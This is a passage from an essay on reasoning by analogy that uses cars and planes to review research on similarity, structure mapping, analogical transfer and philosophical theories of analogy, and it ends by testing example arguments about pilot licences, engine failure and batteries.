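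Other experiments in the same paper are harder to reconcile with a single fixed degree of similarity. In one, most people said that West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were. Most people in a second group, asked which pair was more different, also chose the two Germanys. Tversky explained that his subjects knew a lot about the Germanys, and so could think of many similarities and many differences. People pay more attention to the similarities when asked about similarity, and to the differences when asked about difference. Cars and planes are also very familiar, so the same person might well call them unusually similar or unusually different, depending on the question.

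How similar two things seem also depends on what else they are compared with. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. With Poland on the list, people seem to have grouped the countries by political system, which at the time put Austria with Sweden. With Norway on the list, they seem to have grouped them by geography, which put Austria with Hungary. Someone can therefore make two technologies seem somewhat more similar by choosing which others to mention.

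The order in which two things are compared also affects how similar people judge them to be. People judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. The contrast model allows for this by making α larger than β, so that the features of the first thing named count for more. Also, if one thing is similar to a second, and the second to a third, the first need not be similar to the third. Tversky's example, adapted from William James, is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. Likewise, a car is like a plane because both carry people, and a plane is like a kite because both stay up by lift, but a car is not much like a kite.

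### Where the respects come from

Quine thought that people and animals are born with a rough standard of similarity. An animal that has been rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some such standard, Quine argued, no creature could form a habit, because everything it met would be "equally alike and equally different". This is very close to the situation in the ugly duckling theorem, where all predicates count equally because logic doesn't favor any of them. On Quine's view, we avoid that situation because our nervous systems give some predicates more weight than others.

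That would explain why people find some things similar, but it doesn't show that they are right to. Quine suggested that natural selection shaped people's sense of similarity to fit regularities in nature well enough for simple predictions. He added that this sense changes as people grow up, and that science eventually replaces it with standards based on theories. For example, a whale looks like a fish, but biologists group it with mammals.

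Natural selection has not had time to adapt our sense of similarity to machines such as aircraft. If Quine is right, we should trust our first impressions of how similar two machines are less than our first impressions of two berries, and we should be more willing to give up our impressions of the machines once we know how they work. This supports comparing technologies by mechanism. However, people also have plenty of experience of what technologies are for, and that experience can correct their impressions too.

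The psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) replied to Goodman more directly in *Respects for Similarity*. They accepted that similarity is flexible, but argued that comparing two things helps determine the respects in which they are similar. In one experiment, they showed 24 students pairs of drawings and asked what the two drawings in each pair had in common and how they differed. Most pairs included an ambiguous drawing, such as a comb-like shape that could be seen as having three prongs or four. Some students saw it beside a shape that clearly had three prongs, and others saw it beside one that clearly had four.

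The students tended to interpret an ambiguous drawing so that it matched the drawing next to it. On average, 15.75 of their descriptions of an ambiguous drawing agreed with the drawing next to it, and only 4.86 agreed with the alternative that other students saw. But when the features were clear, the students mostly mentioned properties that distinguished the two drawings.

So people can understand "A is like B" without being told how A and B are alike, because the two things suggest a respect in which to compare them. This answers Goodman's complaint that the phrase is nearly empty well, but it is much less reassuring for anyone who wants to learn about a new technology by comparing it with an old one. Most people know little about a technology when it first appears, so it is more like the ambiguous drawing than the clear one. If they compare it with something familiar, they may think they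 have discovered a likeness that the comparison led them to read into it.

### When nobody knows which features matter

Medin and colleagues argue that overall similarity is also useful in practice. Someone who doesn't know what makes snakes dangerous can still notice that an unfamiliar snake looks more like a rattlesnake than a garter snake, and keep away from it. In their view, Goodman overlooked the benefit of combining many features. We can infer very little about one thing from another if they share only one known property, but if they share many, they are more likely to also share some that nobody has checked.

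This seems right, but it works best for things with a common source, like Millikan's Plymouth Valiants. Cars and planes share many features but are much less closely connected, so their known similarities are weaker evidence that they share another.

The consequences of a mistake also matter. Someone who avoids a harmless snake loses almost nothing, but people have died from eating death cap mushrooms because they look much like edible paddy straw mushrooms. A rough impression of overall similarity is a reasonable guide when we can't find out more and caution has little downside, but it doesn't justify skipping a test that would settle the matter.

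### Manheim and Byrnes on biological risk

In 2024 two researchers argued about whether an analogy can be bad in general or only for a particular purpose. David Manheim, who works on biosecurity and AI policy, had published *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* on the forum LessWrong. He argued that the differences between the two risks were "much more compelling than the analogies". Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and are increasingly understood by medicine, while AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, courts or markets. Countries had long had rules for reporting diseases and handling dangerous samples, but he thought AI had no comparable standards.

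Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had no objection to listing differences, but he rejected the suggestion that people should add up the similarities and subtract the differences to get a "General Factor of Analogizability". He asked whether he and Manheim were more alike than different, and said the question was meaningless. The two men are nearly identical in a discussion of how hearts work across the animal kingdom, but they may have little in common in a discussion of films. On his view, a difference between two things can undermine a particular point someone makes by comparing them, but not the comparison in general.

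Manheim replied that ideal reasoners would consider each kind of similarity separately, but that people weren't doing so. Adapting Byrnes's example, he said that if people were claiming that anyone who disliked Steve would probably dislike David too, it would be fair to tell them that Steve was a poor guide to what David was like and that they should be more careful. He was happy with comparisons with a stated point, such as that COVID-19 had shown the need to act early against anything that grows exponentially. He opposed the bare claim that governments should regulate AI as they regulate pathogens, because it lets people carry over whatever they like from pathogens to AI.

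Byrnes has the stronger argument about what similarity is, and his position is essentially Goodman's. Manheim's claim was about how people behave, and he based it on his own experience of such discussions. The experiment with the ambiguous drawings gives his claim some support, though, because it shows how readily people read the features of one thing into another. That tendency would also explain why it helps to name the respect in which two things are similar, since this tells listeners which features not to carry over. Others, such as Matthew Barnett, would go further and use far fewer analogies of any kind about AI.

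Manheim and Byrnes disagreed less by the end. Manheim offered to change his title to say that biorisk was "often" an unhelpful analogy, or that it was misleading "as a general analogy", and Byrnes thought either would be an improvement.

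## Surface features and relational structure

Tversky's formula treats a technology as a list of features. A car's list might include "has wheels" and "has an engine", but the formula cannot represent that the engine turns the wheels. In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed that such connections make one analogy better than another. On her view, "they both have wheels" is a poor basis for an analogy because nothing else depends on it.

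### Structure mapping

Gentner's theory, called structure mapping, divides what a person knows about the source and the target into objects, attributes, relations and higher-order relations. Objects are the things involved, such as a car, its engine and the road. An attribute describes one object, such as the car being red. A relation connects two or more objects, such as the engine turning the wheels. A higher-order relation connects other relations. The most common example is cause, as when the engine turning the wheels causes the car to move.

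In an analogy, the relations match, but the objects can be completely different. Gentner and Forbus (2025) give an example from Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court justice. In 2013 the Court struck down part of the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in elections. Ginsburg dissented, comparing the decision to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. A law looks nothing like an umbrella, but both prevent a harm, and in both cases someone treats the absence of that harm as a reason to discard the protection.

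The matching has to follow two rules. Each object in the source can correspond to only one object in the target, and if two relations match, the objects with the same roles in them must correspond too. Gentner and Forbus illustrate both rules with "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." The two chases match, so the chasers, Fido and Fluffy, correspond, and so do the animals being chased, Fluffy and Squeaky. Fluffy in the first sentence therefore can't also correspond to Fluffy in the second, even though they are the same animal.

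When several sets of matches satisfy both rules, people prefer relations connected by higher-order relations to the same number of isolated ones, according to Gentner's systematicity principle.

Since 1986 researchers have run the theory as a computer program called the structure-mapping engine. In one example, it uses the flow of water to explain the flow of heat. In the source, a pipe connects a large beaker to a small vial, and higher pressure in the beaker causes water to flow into the vial. In the target, a metal bar connects warm coffee to an ice cube, the coffee is hotter, and heat flows along the bar.

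The program first makes every match it can, however weak. It matches water with coffee because both are liquids, and the beaker's greater width with the coffee's greater temperature. Next it groups the matches into clusters that follow the two rules, and scores each cluster by how many statements and levels of relations it contains. The cluster that pairs pressure with temperature and water flow with heat flow scores 0.98. The one based on width scores 0.02, and the one based on both being liquids scores 0.0004. Finally, the program copies to the target anything that is connected to the winning cluster in the source but missing from the target. Here it infers that the difference in temperature causes the heat to flow. Gentner calls this a candidate inference because it could be false.

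### A car and a propeller plane

We can do something similar by hand for a car and a propeller plane. As a rough substitute for the program's scoring, we can give each matching statement one point, plus one more for every causal statement it is part of.

| Car | Propeller plane | Points |
|---|---|---|
| (a) the engine turns the wheels | (a) the engine turns the propeller | 2 |
| (b) the wheels push back on the road | (b) the propeller pushes back on the air | 3 |
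| (c) the road pushes the car forward | (c) the air pushes the plane forward | 2 |
| (a) causes (b) | (a) causes (b) | 1 |
| (b) causes (c) | (b) causes (c) | 1 |
| has wheels | has wheels | 1 |

The first five rows form a single causal chain worth 9 points. "Has wheels" isn't part of any causal statement here, so it gets 1 point, as a shared colour would.

In this mapping, the car's wheels correspond to the plane's propeller because those are the parts the engines turn. Each part can have only one counterpart, so the car's wheels can't also correspond to the plane's wheels, for the same reason that Fluffy can't correspond to Fluffy. Matching the machines this way means giving up the most obvious similarity between them.

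The chain supports a prediction about propellers. A car's wheels can spin on ice without moving the car much, because they have too little to push against. The same reasoning suggests that a propeller will work less well in thin air, and a propeller turning at a given speed does produce less thrust at high altitude.

A shared function can score low or high on this scale. "Carries people" is a relation, since it connects a vehicle with its passengers, but on its own would get 1 point, like "has wheels". It scores higher if a person also knows what carrying people leads to. Someone who knows why roads fill up at the start of the school holidays can match a whole causal chain between cars and planes, while someone who knows only that both are "for transport" has matched one statement. On Larry Wright's account, a function always involves at least one causal link. For example, manufacturers keep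 making cars partly because cars carry people. So a shared function usually ranks above a shared attribute but below a mechanism that someone can trace step by step.

People's judgments seem to partly fit this ranking. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993), in *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, describe earlier research in which people preferred comparisons like "a camera is like a tape recorder" to comparisons like "the sun is like an orange". Cameras and tape recorders both make recordings, while the sun and an orange only look alike.

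Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard agreed that structure matters, but they gave purpose a separate role. In their model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the reasoner's goals and the apparent similarity of the objects also count for or against each possible match.

### What comes to mind and what convinces

Structure can only help people who notice it. The best-known experiments on whether people notice it use a problem that the psychologist Karl Duncker published in 1945. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are destructive only where they meet.

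Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a story similar in structure to the tumour problem. A general wants to capture a fortress, but mines on the roads will explode under any large force. He divides his army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all reach the fortress at once. After being told that the story might help with the tumour problem, 76% of the students who had read it proposed some version of the solution, compared with 8% of students who had read no story.

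A third group read about a general who has to stage a parade that the whole country can see and hear. He also sends small groups down the roads to a fortress, but his goal is the procession itself, and it hardly matters that the groups meet. Of these students, 49% solved the problem. Both stories have a general, a fortress and roads, so the lower figure is most likely due to the parade's different aim.

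These students knew that the story might be useful. In another experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly to test their memory, and then tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 who received a hint that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who received no hint, 3 solved it, and 2 of those said they hadn't thought of using the stories. The two groups had remembered the fortress story equally well. According to a summary of such experiments by Pedone et al. (2001), about 10% of people solve the problem with no story, about 30% with a story from a very different field, and roughly another 50% after a hint.

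*Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (Gick and Holyoak, 1983) tested ways to help people notice the analogy. Having students summarise one story made little difference, and neither did giving them its principle in words or as a diagram. Students did better when they read two stories, such as the one about the general and one about firefighters who attack a blaze from several sides, and described how they were alike. The comparison probably gave them a general idea of converging forces, which they could then recognise in a problem set in a hospital.

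Surface likeness also helps people notice an analogy. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, tested 21 students whose psychology textbook explained the tumour problem. Several days after the students had discussed it in class, the researchers asked them how to mend the filament in a sealed lightbulb with a laser that would break the glass at full strength. Of these students, 81% suggested using several weak lasers, compared with 10% of a small group whose textbooks didn't mention the tumour problem. A laser resembles the X-rays in the tumour problem much more than an army does.

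Gentner's 1993 study with Rattermann and Forbus separated the two kinds of likeness more thoroughly. In one experiment, 36 students read a set of stories. One was about Karla, a hawk, who sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. He shoots at her and misses, she gives him some of her feathers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. A week later, the students read 20 new stories and wrote down any story from the first set that came to mind.

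Each new story resembled an old one in a particular way. One version of Karla's story replaced her with a country that makes supercomputers. Its neighbour attacks with badly aimed missiles, the country offers to sell it computers, and the neighbour promises never to attack again. In another version, an eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise of safety, but he shoots her anyway, with a bolt that carries her feathers. Other students rated each pair of stories from 1 to 5 on overall similarity and, separately, on how well they could predict one story from the other, which the researchers called soundness.

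| What the new story shared with the old one | Old story came to mind | Soundness | Overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| events, characters and causal plot | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| events and characters | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| events and causal plot | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| events only | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

The eagle story reminded people of Karla far more often than the country story did, but people thought the country story was the better match. Across all the pairs, the correlation between how sound people judged a match to be and how often it brought the old story to mind was 0.008, practically zero. The results for memory varied with the materials and the students. In an earlier experiment at MIT, 44% of the purely structural matches brought the old story to mind, compared with 78% of the surface matches. In a later one, even stories that shared only characters and settings brought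 the old story to mind more often than structural matches did, 17% versus 7%.

Gentner and colleagues explain this with a two-stage model of memory. A quick search compares the new case with everything in memory, using something like a list of features. A slower process then compares the structure of the new case with that of the few cases the search found. A sound analogy between cases that share few features tends to fail at the first stage.

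Critics objected that people rarely need to recall stories an experimenter gave them a week ago. They pointed to studies in which people produced many more structural analogies when trying to persuade someone. But those people could have made up their analogies on the spot instead of remembering them. Gentner reports a 2015 study by Trench and Minervino that dealt with both problems by using films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants were given a new situation with the same structure as one in a film and asked to argue by analogy. The film was used by 70% of them if the situation also looked similar, and by 30% if it didn't.

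Gentner adds that surface and structure often go together in ordinary life, so a surface match can lead people to a useful analogy. She also says that experts are better than novices at recalling cases by structure alone. Still, a person who sees a new machine with wheels will probably think of other things with wheels before thinking of a machine that works the same way. Coming to mind first is therefore weak evidence that a comparison is good.

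### Function and artifact categories

Many psychologists have thought that people classify artifacts mainly by function. Lance Rips, for example, found that people tend to call an object a lampshade, even if it looks like an umbrella, when they learn that its manufacturer intended it as a lampshade.

Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, tested whether function determines which category an object belongs to. For 12 everyday categories, they described objects that had the usual function but a strange appearance. One object was made of rubber, with buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves, and people wore it over a shirt for warmth. Forty people rated whether each object belonged to its category, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). Ordinary examples averaged 6.58, while the strange ones averaged 4.35. Five of the 12 strange objects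 fell below the midpoint, so having the right function was not always enough for people to accept an object as a member of the category.

In a second experiment, 56 people read about objects that looked normal but had the wrong function. One was wedge-shaped, with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides, but it was a fully automatic device for collecting sea life that nobody could board. Even when a description ruled out the usual function, the average rating was 4.14, and 7 of the 12 objects scored above the midpoint. The usual function was therefore not strictly necessary either. Further experiments the two researchers published in 1992 also suggested this.

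One could object that Malt and Johnson defined the functions too narrowly, and that a boat is for carrying anything over water. They reply that rafts, life preservers and cruise ships would then have the same function, so that function couldn't explain why people call something a boat. This is again the problem of how broadly to describe a function.

The average ratings for the strange objects are close to 4, which stood for "can't decide", so the experiments show that function doesn't settle what people call a thing, though it could still have a strong influence. The experiments also didn't test what people predict about the objects. Someone might refuse to call the rubber garment a sweater and still expect it to sell better in winter.

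In 1994, Evan Heit and Joshua Rubinstein studied how people extend what they know about one animal to another. When the property was anatomical, such as having a certain kind of liver, people were more willing to infer that hawks had it if chickens did than if tigers did. When it was a habit, such as preferring to feed at night, they were more willing to infer it from tigers. Hawks and chickens are both birds, but hawks and tigers both hunt, which is the closest thing in the experiment to a shared function. The kind of similarity people rely on therefore seems to depend on the property, even when no one tells them which to use.

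### Does structure beat surface?

These studies describe how people judge and don't establish how they should. When Gentner's students called a pair of stories sound, they meant they felt able to predict one from the other. No experiment tested whether preferring structure leads to more true conclusions about the world. As a rule for reasoning, "structure beats surface" has at least three kinds of counterexample.

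Shared structure can be easy to find. Achinstein's absurd argument from swans to line segments has plenty of it, because the two relations obey the same logical rules. Shared causal structure can be just as easy to find. More drivers lead to more petrol stations, which lead to more drivers, just as more debt leads to more interest, which leads to more debt. The two loops have the same structure, but that gives a government that caps interest rates no reason to cap the number of petrol stations.

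The score also depends on the detail and wording of the descriptions. The car and the plane got 9 points for a chain of three steps. If the table had divided "the engine turns the wheels" into steps for the pistons, crankshaft and so on, and done the same for the propeller, the score would have gone up without the machines becoming any more alike. People can also create matches by using more general words. Gentner and Forbus note that a dog racing after a cat and a woman repeatedly texting a man can both count as "pursuing". Researchers used to write most of the program's descriptions by hand but now get most of them from other software. This makes it harder to tailor a description to a desired result, but the score still depends on what the description includes.

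A second counterexample is more serious, because the analogy with more shared structure is the weaker one. In 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay argued that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Antarctica shares more with Mars today, including freezing temperatures and their effects on living things, than with Mars 3.5 billion years ago, when the planet was probably warmer. By the systematicity principle, the Antarctic microbes should be stronger evidence for life on Mars today than for life on ancient Mars.

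Cold makes life harder even for the microbes that survive it, so a warmer Mars would have been a more likely home for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that systematicity can mislead unless we know whether each shared factor helps or hinders the result. For example, if a car with worn brakes manages to stop before a wall, we can be more confident that a similar car with new brakes will stop than that another car with worn brakes will, although the two cars with worn brakes are more alike.

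In the third kind of counterexample, a surface feature is good evidence. The Moche, who lived in Peru well over a thousand years ago, put odd marks on the necks of their clay pots. Potters in Peru today use such marks to show who owns each pot when several people share a kiln. Archaeologists have inferred that the Moche used their marks for the same purpose. The inference starts from how the marks look, because nobody can observe how the Moche used them.

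This likeness is informative partly because the marks have so little practical use. Any two jugs will have an opening, since people have to pour from them, but a mark on the neck doesn't help a pot hold water. A custom handed down through generations could explain why old and modern potters in the same region both made such marks, but the demands of the task can't. Ruth Millikan thought this kind of copying made such inferences work. Some archaeologists dispute how much to rely on comparisons like this. Descent also matters when comparing rock art. Modern San people in southern Africa use certain images in shamanic practices, and similar images appear in ancient rock art, some made by their ancestors and some found in Europe. The comparison with the San's own ancestors seems safer, because customs could have passed directly from them to the modern San.

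A surface feature can also be a sign of a hidden mechanism. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds that might relieve muscle spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. The curved tails suggested that the two drugs were doing something similar in the body, and the compounds also resembled morphine chemically. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests on animals and people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

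### When wheels are informative

Holyoak and Koh count a feature as structural if it affects whether a plan achieves its goal, and as surface if changing it would make no difference. The fortress and the tumour differ in many ways, but only their central position matters to the solution. Having several sources of rays is also structural, because the plan would fail if the hospital had only one. Wheels are hard to classify under this definition because they can be structural for one question and superficial for another.

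A plane's wheels are often part of the relational structure when it is on the ground. When a car drives fast on a wet road, a film of water can lift its tyres off the surface, so the brakes hardly slow it down. A driver who knows this would be right to expect the same of a plane that lands fast on a wet runway, because its wheels also help to stop it.

Wheels can also be informative in the way that the curved tail was. Someone who finds an unfamiliar machine with wheels in a warehouse can guess that people move it around and that it needs a fairly smooth floor. Manufacturers seldom pay for wheels that nobody will use. Wheels under a plane suggest that it needs firm ground to land on, whereas floats suggest that it lands on water.

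Wheels are close to useless for answering many other questions. Suitcases, office chairs and hospital beds also have wheels. Once a plane is in the air, its wheels no longer hold it up, and many planes fold them away. Having wheels is therefore no reason to think that a plane can stop safely if its engine fails, or that airports will be busy in July.

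## How to decide which features matter

A shared feature such as wheels can support one conclusion about a plane but not another, so adding up similarities isn't enough to decide which conclusions to draw.

John Stuart Mill proposed an unusually exact rule of this kind. If two things share nine of their ten known properties, he thought, any further property of one has a 0.9 probability of belonging to the other. The economist Roy Harrod formalised the idea in 1956 by treating the known properties as a random sample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the ratio depends on how people count properties, and that the sample isn't random. People will list similarities if they favour the conclusion and differences if they don't.

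Even if everyone agreed on how many features two things share, the count wouldn't show which features matter. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), Davies and Russell describe two men, Bob and John, who both own 1982 Mustang hatchbacks. John's is worth about $3,500, so Bob's probably is too, because a car's model has a lot to do with its price. But if John's is red, that is no reason to think Bob's is, because a car's model has very little to do with its colour.

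Philosophers agree that a good argument needs some such connection, but disagree about what kind it must be and whether anyone can describe it in general terms.

### Hesse's conditions

Mary Hesse, who set out analogies in two columns, gave three conditions for an acceptable argument:

- Some of the similarities between source and target are observable.
- In the source, the known similarities are causally connected with the projected property.
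- Nobody has shown that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source.

She didn't define "essential", but suggested that it covers whatever has a close causal connection with the known similarities.

Suppose someone argues that a plane can stop safely when its engine fails because it has wheels, as a car does. Wheels are observable and causally connected with stopping, since a car stops by braking its wheels against the road. The argument therefore meets two of the conditions, but it fails the remaining one because a plane in flight has no road to brake against.

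The observability condition is probably too strict. The same equation describes how voltage drives current through a wire and how pressure drives an ideal fluid through a pipe, and physicists have learned a lot from such shared equations. In mathematics there is nothing to observe. The causal condition is also too strict, because a strong correlation can support an argument before anyone knows the cause. Benjamin Franklin knew of no causal link between his twelve likenesses and the attraction of lightning to metal points.

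More seriously, Hesse's conditions treat some differences as essential whatever the argument is for. Physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid. They later discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved, since an engine turns some of it into work. Hesse thought this made the analogy unacceptable. It does rule out using the analogy in an argument about steam engines. But hardly any heat turns into work on its way through the wall of a house, so the analogy still works for insulation, and engineers still calculate the heat loss much as they would calculate a flow through a pipe.

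### Bartha's articulation model

Paul Bartha's articulation model avoids this problem by requiring a person to first explain how the known similarities are connected with the projected property in the source. Bartha calls this connection the prior association. It can be a causal relationship, a mathematical proof, a correlation or a link between a thing's form and its function. The features essential to it are the critical factors. The argument also needs potential for generalization, meaning there is no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target.

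Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, turns potential for generalization into two tests. We must know that the target has at least one critical factor, and we must not know of any that it lacks. If an argument passes both tests, its conclusion is worth investigating.

One of his examples comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Is the cube likewise the largest of all boxes whose edges have the same total length? A box has depth and a rectangle doesn't, which looks like an essential difference if anything does. But Bartha tells us to look at the proof for rectangles. If the sides are x and y, a fixed perimeter means that x + y equals some constant c, so the area is

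x(c − x).

Calculus shows that the area is largest when x = c/2, which makes the rectangle a square. The proof uses formulas for area and perimeter, the fact that the perimeter is fixed, and a theorem for finding the largest value of a function. Boxes have a counterpart of each, including a version of the theorem for two variables. The conjecture about boxes is therefore worth trying to prove, and it is true.

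A functional prior association links a feature of the source with a job that the feature does. Norton notes that in Bartha's model such links are only inductive, so one makes the other likely without guaranteeing it. For example, the straps on a car's seats are there to hold people in place when the car stops suddenly. Someone boarding a plane for the first time could see straps on the seats and infer that they do the same job. The critical factors are that people sit in the seats and that the machine can throw them about, and both are true of a plane.

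Inferring a feature from its job is riskier. Our passenger might have guessed that a plane would have something to hold people in their seats, but not that it would be a strap, since roller coasters use a bar for the same job.

In the model, a shared function such as carrying people is therefore one similarity among others. It supports a conclusion only if someone can explain how the projected property relates to carrying people.

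Norton mainly objects that the model leaves too much to intuition. To apply it, a person already has to know which causal claims, explanations and correlations in the source are sound. A complete set of rules for analogy would also need rules for judging these. Bartha accepts this, but says he never set out to write a complete logic. He imagines an advocate presenting an analogy to a polite and moderately sceptical critic, and wants to help the two of them see what they should be arguing about.

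### Norton's material theory

Norton thinks philosophers were wrong to look for general conditions at all. In his material theory, each good argument from analogy rests on a particular fact that covers both source and target, and that fact differs from one argument to the next.

Galileo inferred that there were mountains on the Moon from the fact that the moving dark patches there are shadows cast by straight rays of sunlight. A point that lights up ahead of the advancing edge of daylight must be high enough to catch the sun, and Galileo used geometry to calculate that the tallest mountain was about four miles high. The Earth was only a convenient illustration. Norton remarks that Galileo could just as well have thought of someone turning to face a lantern in a dark room, whose nose lights up before the rest of the face.

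Norton also takes an example from engineering. A hot gas flowing through a pipe loses momentum to the walls by friction, and it also loses heat to them. The friction is fairly easy to measure and the heat loss is much harder, so engineers estimate one from the other with a rule they call the Reynolds analogy:

f/8 = St.

Here f measures the friction and St, the Stanton number, measures the transfer of heat. Engineers judged this analogy by measuring both quantities, not by listing ways in which friction resembles heating. They found that the equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow, but wrong for liquids and for smooth flow.

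Bartha replies that people often use an analogy because they don't yet know of a fact that covers both cases. A mathematician who had a general theorem about rectangles, boxes and their counterparts in higher dimensions wouldn't need to guess about cubes. He also points to nineteenth-century physicists who compared glowing hydrogen to a tuning fork. They expected the frequencies of hydrogen's light to form whole-number ratios, as the frequencies of a vibrating string do. They were wrong, but Bartha thinks the idea deserved a test.

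Norton (2020) answers in *Author's responses* that his theory is about what makes an inference good, not how scientists look for good ones. On his theory, the inference about hydrogen and tuning forks is good if some fact connects the two, even if the scientist can't say what that fact is. Otherwise the inference was a fallacy, however sensible it seemed at the time.

Norton and Bartha seem to be mostly answering different questions. Norton says what has to be true for a property to carry over, and Bartha says what to check before anyone knows whether it does. A person comparing a new technology with an old one is usually in the position Bartha describes. But Norton is right that passing Bartha's tests doesn't make a conclusion true, and an hour spent studying the target will often be more useful than an hour spent improving the comparison.

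### Determination rules

Davies and Russell wanted computers to draw conclusions by analogy only when they should. They noticed that the necessary background knowledge has to be neither too weak nor too strong. If we know nothing about how cars get their prices, we can't infer the price of Bob's Mustang from the price of John's. But if we already know that every such Mustang is worth $3,500, we can price Bob's without an analogy to John's.

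Between these extremes, we might know only that such cars are either all worth $3,500 or all worth something else. John's car then settles which. If P is the shared property and Q is the projected one, the rule is

(∀x)(P(x) → Q(x)) ∨ (∀x)(P(x) → ¬Q(x)),

or in words, either everything that is P is also Q, or nothing that is P is Q. Davies and Russell then say that P determines Q.

Many properties have more than two possible values, and for these the rule is that F determines G if, for all x and y,

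F(x) = F(y) → G(x) = G(y).

If F determines G, things that agree on F also agree on G. F can be a list of features, such as a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year, and G can be its price. If we know one car's price, we can infer the price of another car that matches it on F, without knowing in advance which price goes with which list.

A computer that uses such rules can ignore overall similarity. In one of Davies and Russell's examples, it has to infer the native language of Jack, who is British. Giuseppe is a man of the same height as Jack, but he is Italian. Jill is British and speaks English. The computer has a rule that nationality determines native language, so it infers from Jill that Jack speaks English and ignores Giuseppe, who resembles Jack in more of the recorded respects. Most everyday rules of this kind have exceptions, and this one needs an exception for the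 Swiss. Davies proposed a statistical counterpart of determination, called uniformity, in *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988).

The main weakness of this approach is that it requires knowing the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that showing that a determination rule is plausible is at least as hard as justifying the original analogy. For instance, researchers who test drugs on animals don't know every factor that affects how a drug works, so they can't write a rule that covers them all.

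Still, the definition shows what someone assumes when they argue from "they're both vehicles". For "is a vehicle" to determine whether a machine can stop safely when its engine fails, either all vehicles must be able to do so or none can. That is false, because a car can and a plane in flight can't. Being a vehicle does determine whether a machine can injure someone by running into them, since all vehicles can, but nobody needs to study cars to learn this about planes.

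To get a rule that is both true and useful, we have to describe the vehicles more fully. Whether a vehicle can stop where it is depends much more closely on what holds it up once the engine is off. Cars, buses and lorries can stop because they rest on the ground, while planes and helicopters can't because they depend on air moving over wings or rotor blades. Davies and Russell include "structure determines function" in a list of typical rules, followed by "function determines structure (less strongly)". A machine's design largely determines what it can do, but several different designs can usually do the same job.

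### A procedure

These accounts differ over what justifies an argument from analogy, but they suggest much the same way of checking one:

1. Name the projected property precisely enough that the claim could turn out to be false.
2. Say what produces that property in the source. If the conclusion is about what people should do, say what justifies it there.
3. List the features of the source on which this depends.
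4. Check whether the target has each of them.
5. Look for a critical difference. This can be a listed feature that the target lacks, or something in the target that would stop the listed features from having their usual effect.

One way to list the features that matter is to imagine the source without each feature in turn. A car whose engine failed could still stop if it had no seats, but not if it had no road under it, so the list should include the road but not the seats.

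Below, the procedure is applied to three claims about planes that someone might base on cars.

### Licences

Governments require drivers to hold a licence, so perhaps they should require the same of pilots. The conclusion of this argument is about what governments should do, and the danger of driving is a reason to license drivers, not something that causes licensing to be right. A strict reading of Hesse's causal condition would therefore exclude the argument, but Bartha's broader idea of a connection can probably accommodate it.

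The usual case for licensing drivers depends on three features of driving. A driver's mistake can kill passengers and bystanders, driving safely takes skills that people have to learn, and an examiner can identify most people who haven't learned them. Flying has all three. A pilot's mistake can kill everyone on board and people on the ground, flying takes longer to learn than driving, and examiners can test a pilot's skills.

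There seems to be no difference between planes and cars that would justify testing drivers but not pilots. Planes work differently from cars, so a pilot's test has to cover different skills, and a driving licence doesn't entitle anyone to fly. But this affects only what the test should contain.

Shared function largely determines which features matter, provided that the function is described specifically enough. "Carries people" is too broad because it includes lifts, which anyone may operate. "Carries people at speed, under the control of someone who needs skill to do it safely" is about right. It still describes what people use the machine for and what using it demands of them, so a legislator could know that it fits planes without understanding aerodynamics.

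### Stopping when the engine fails

This argument fails for the reason already given. The critical difference is that a car needs the road to stop safely, and a plane in flight has no road under it.

The same plane passes the check while it is on the ground. If an engine fails early enough in the take-off run, the pilot can brake to a stop on the runway, as a driver would on a road. So the relevant feature here is having a surface underneath, and the labels "car" and "plane" only roughly indicate whether a vehicle has one.

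Carrying people is not one of the features that let a car stop. An empty car can stop, and so can a lorry full of gravel. The technologies being compared do share the function of carrying people, but that function has no connection with the ability to stop.

A weaker conclusion, that people can survive the loss of all engine power, happens to be true of both cars and planes. The passengers on the airliner that glided to Gimli survived, but only because a plane can trade height for distance, and nothing about cars would lead anyone to expect that.

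### Batteries

Electric cars have been a commercial success, so someone might conclude that the batteries that suit cars would also suit airliners. The obvious thing to check is how much energy the batteries hold for their weight. These are approximate figures:

| | Watt-hours per kilogram |
|---|---|
| complete battery pack in an electric car | 150–200 |
| the individual cells in such a pack | 250–300 |
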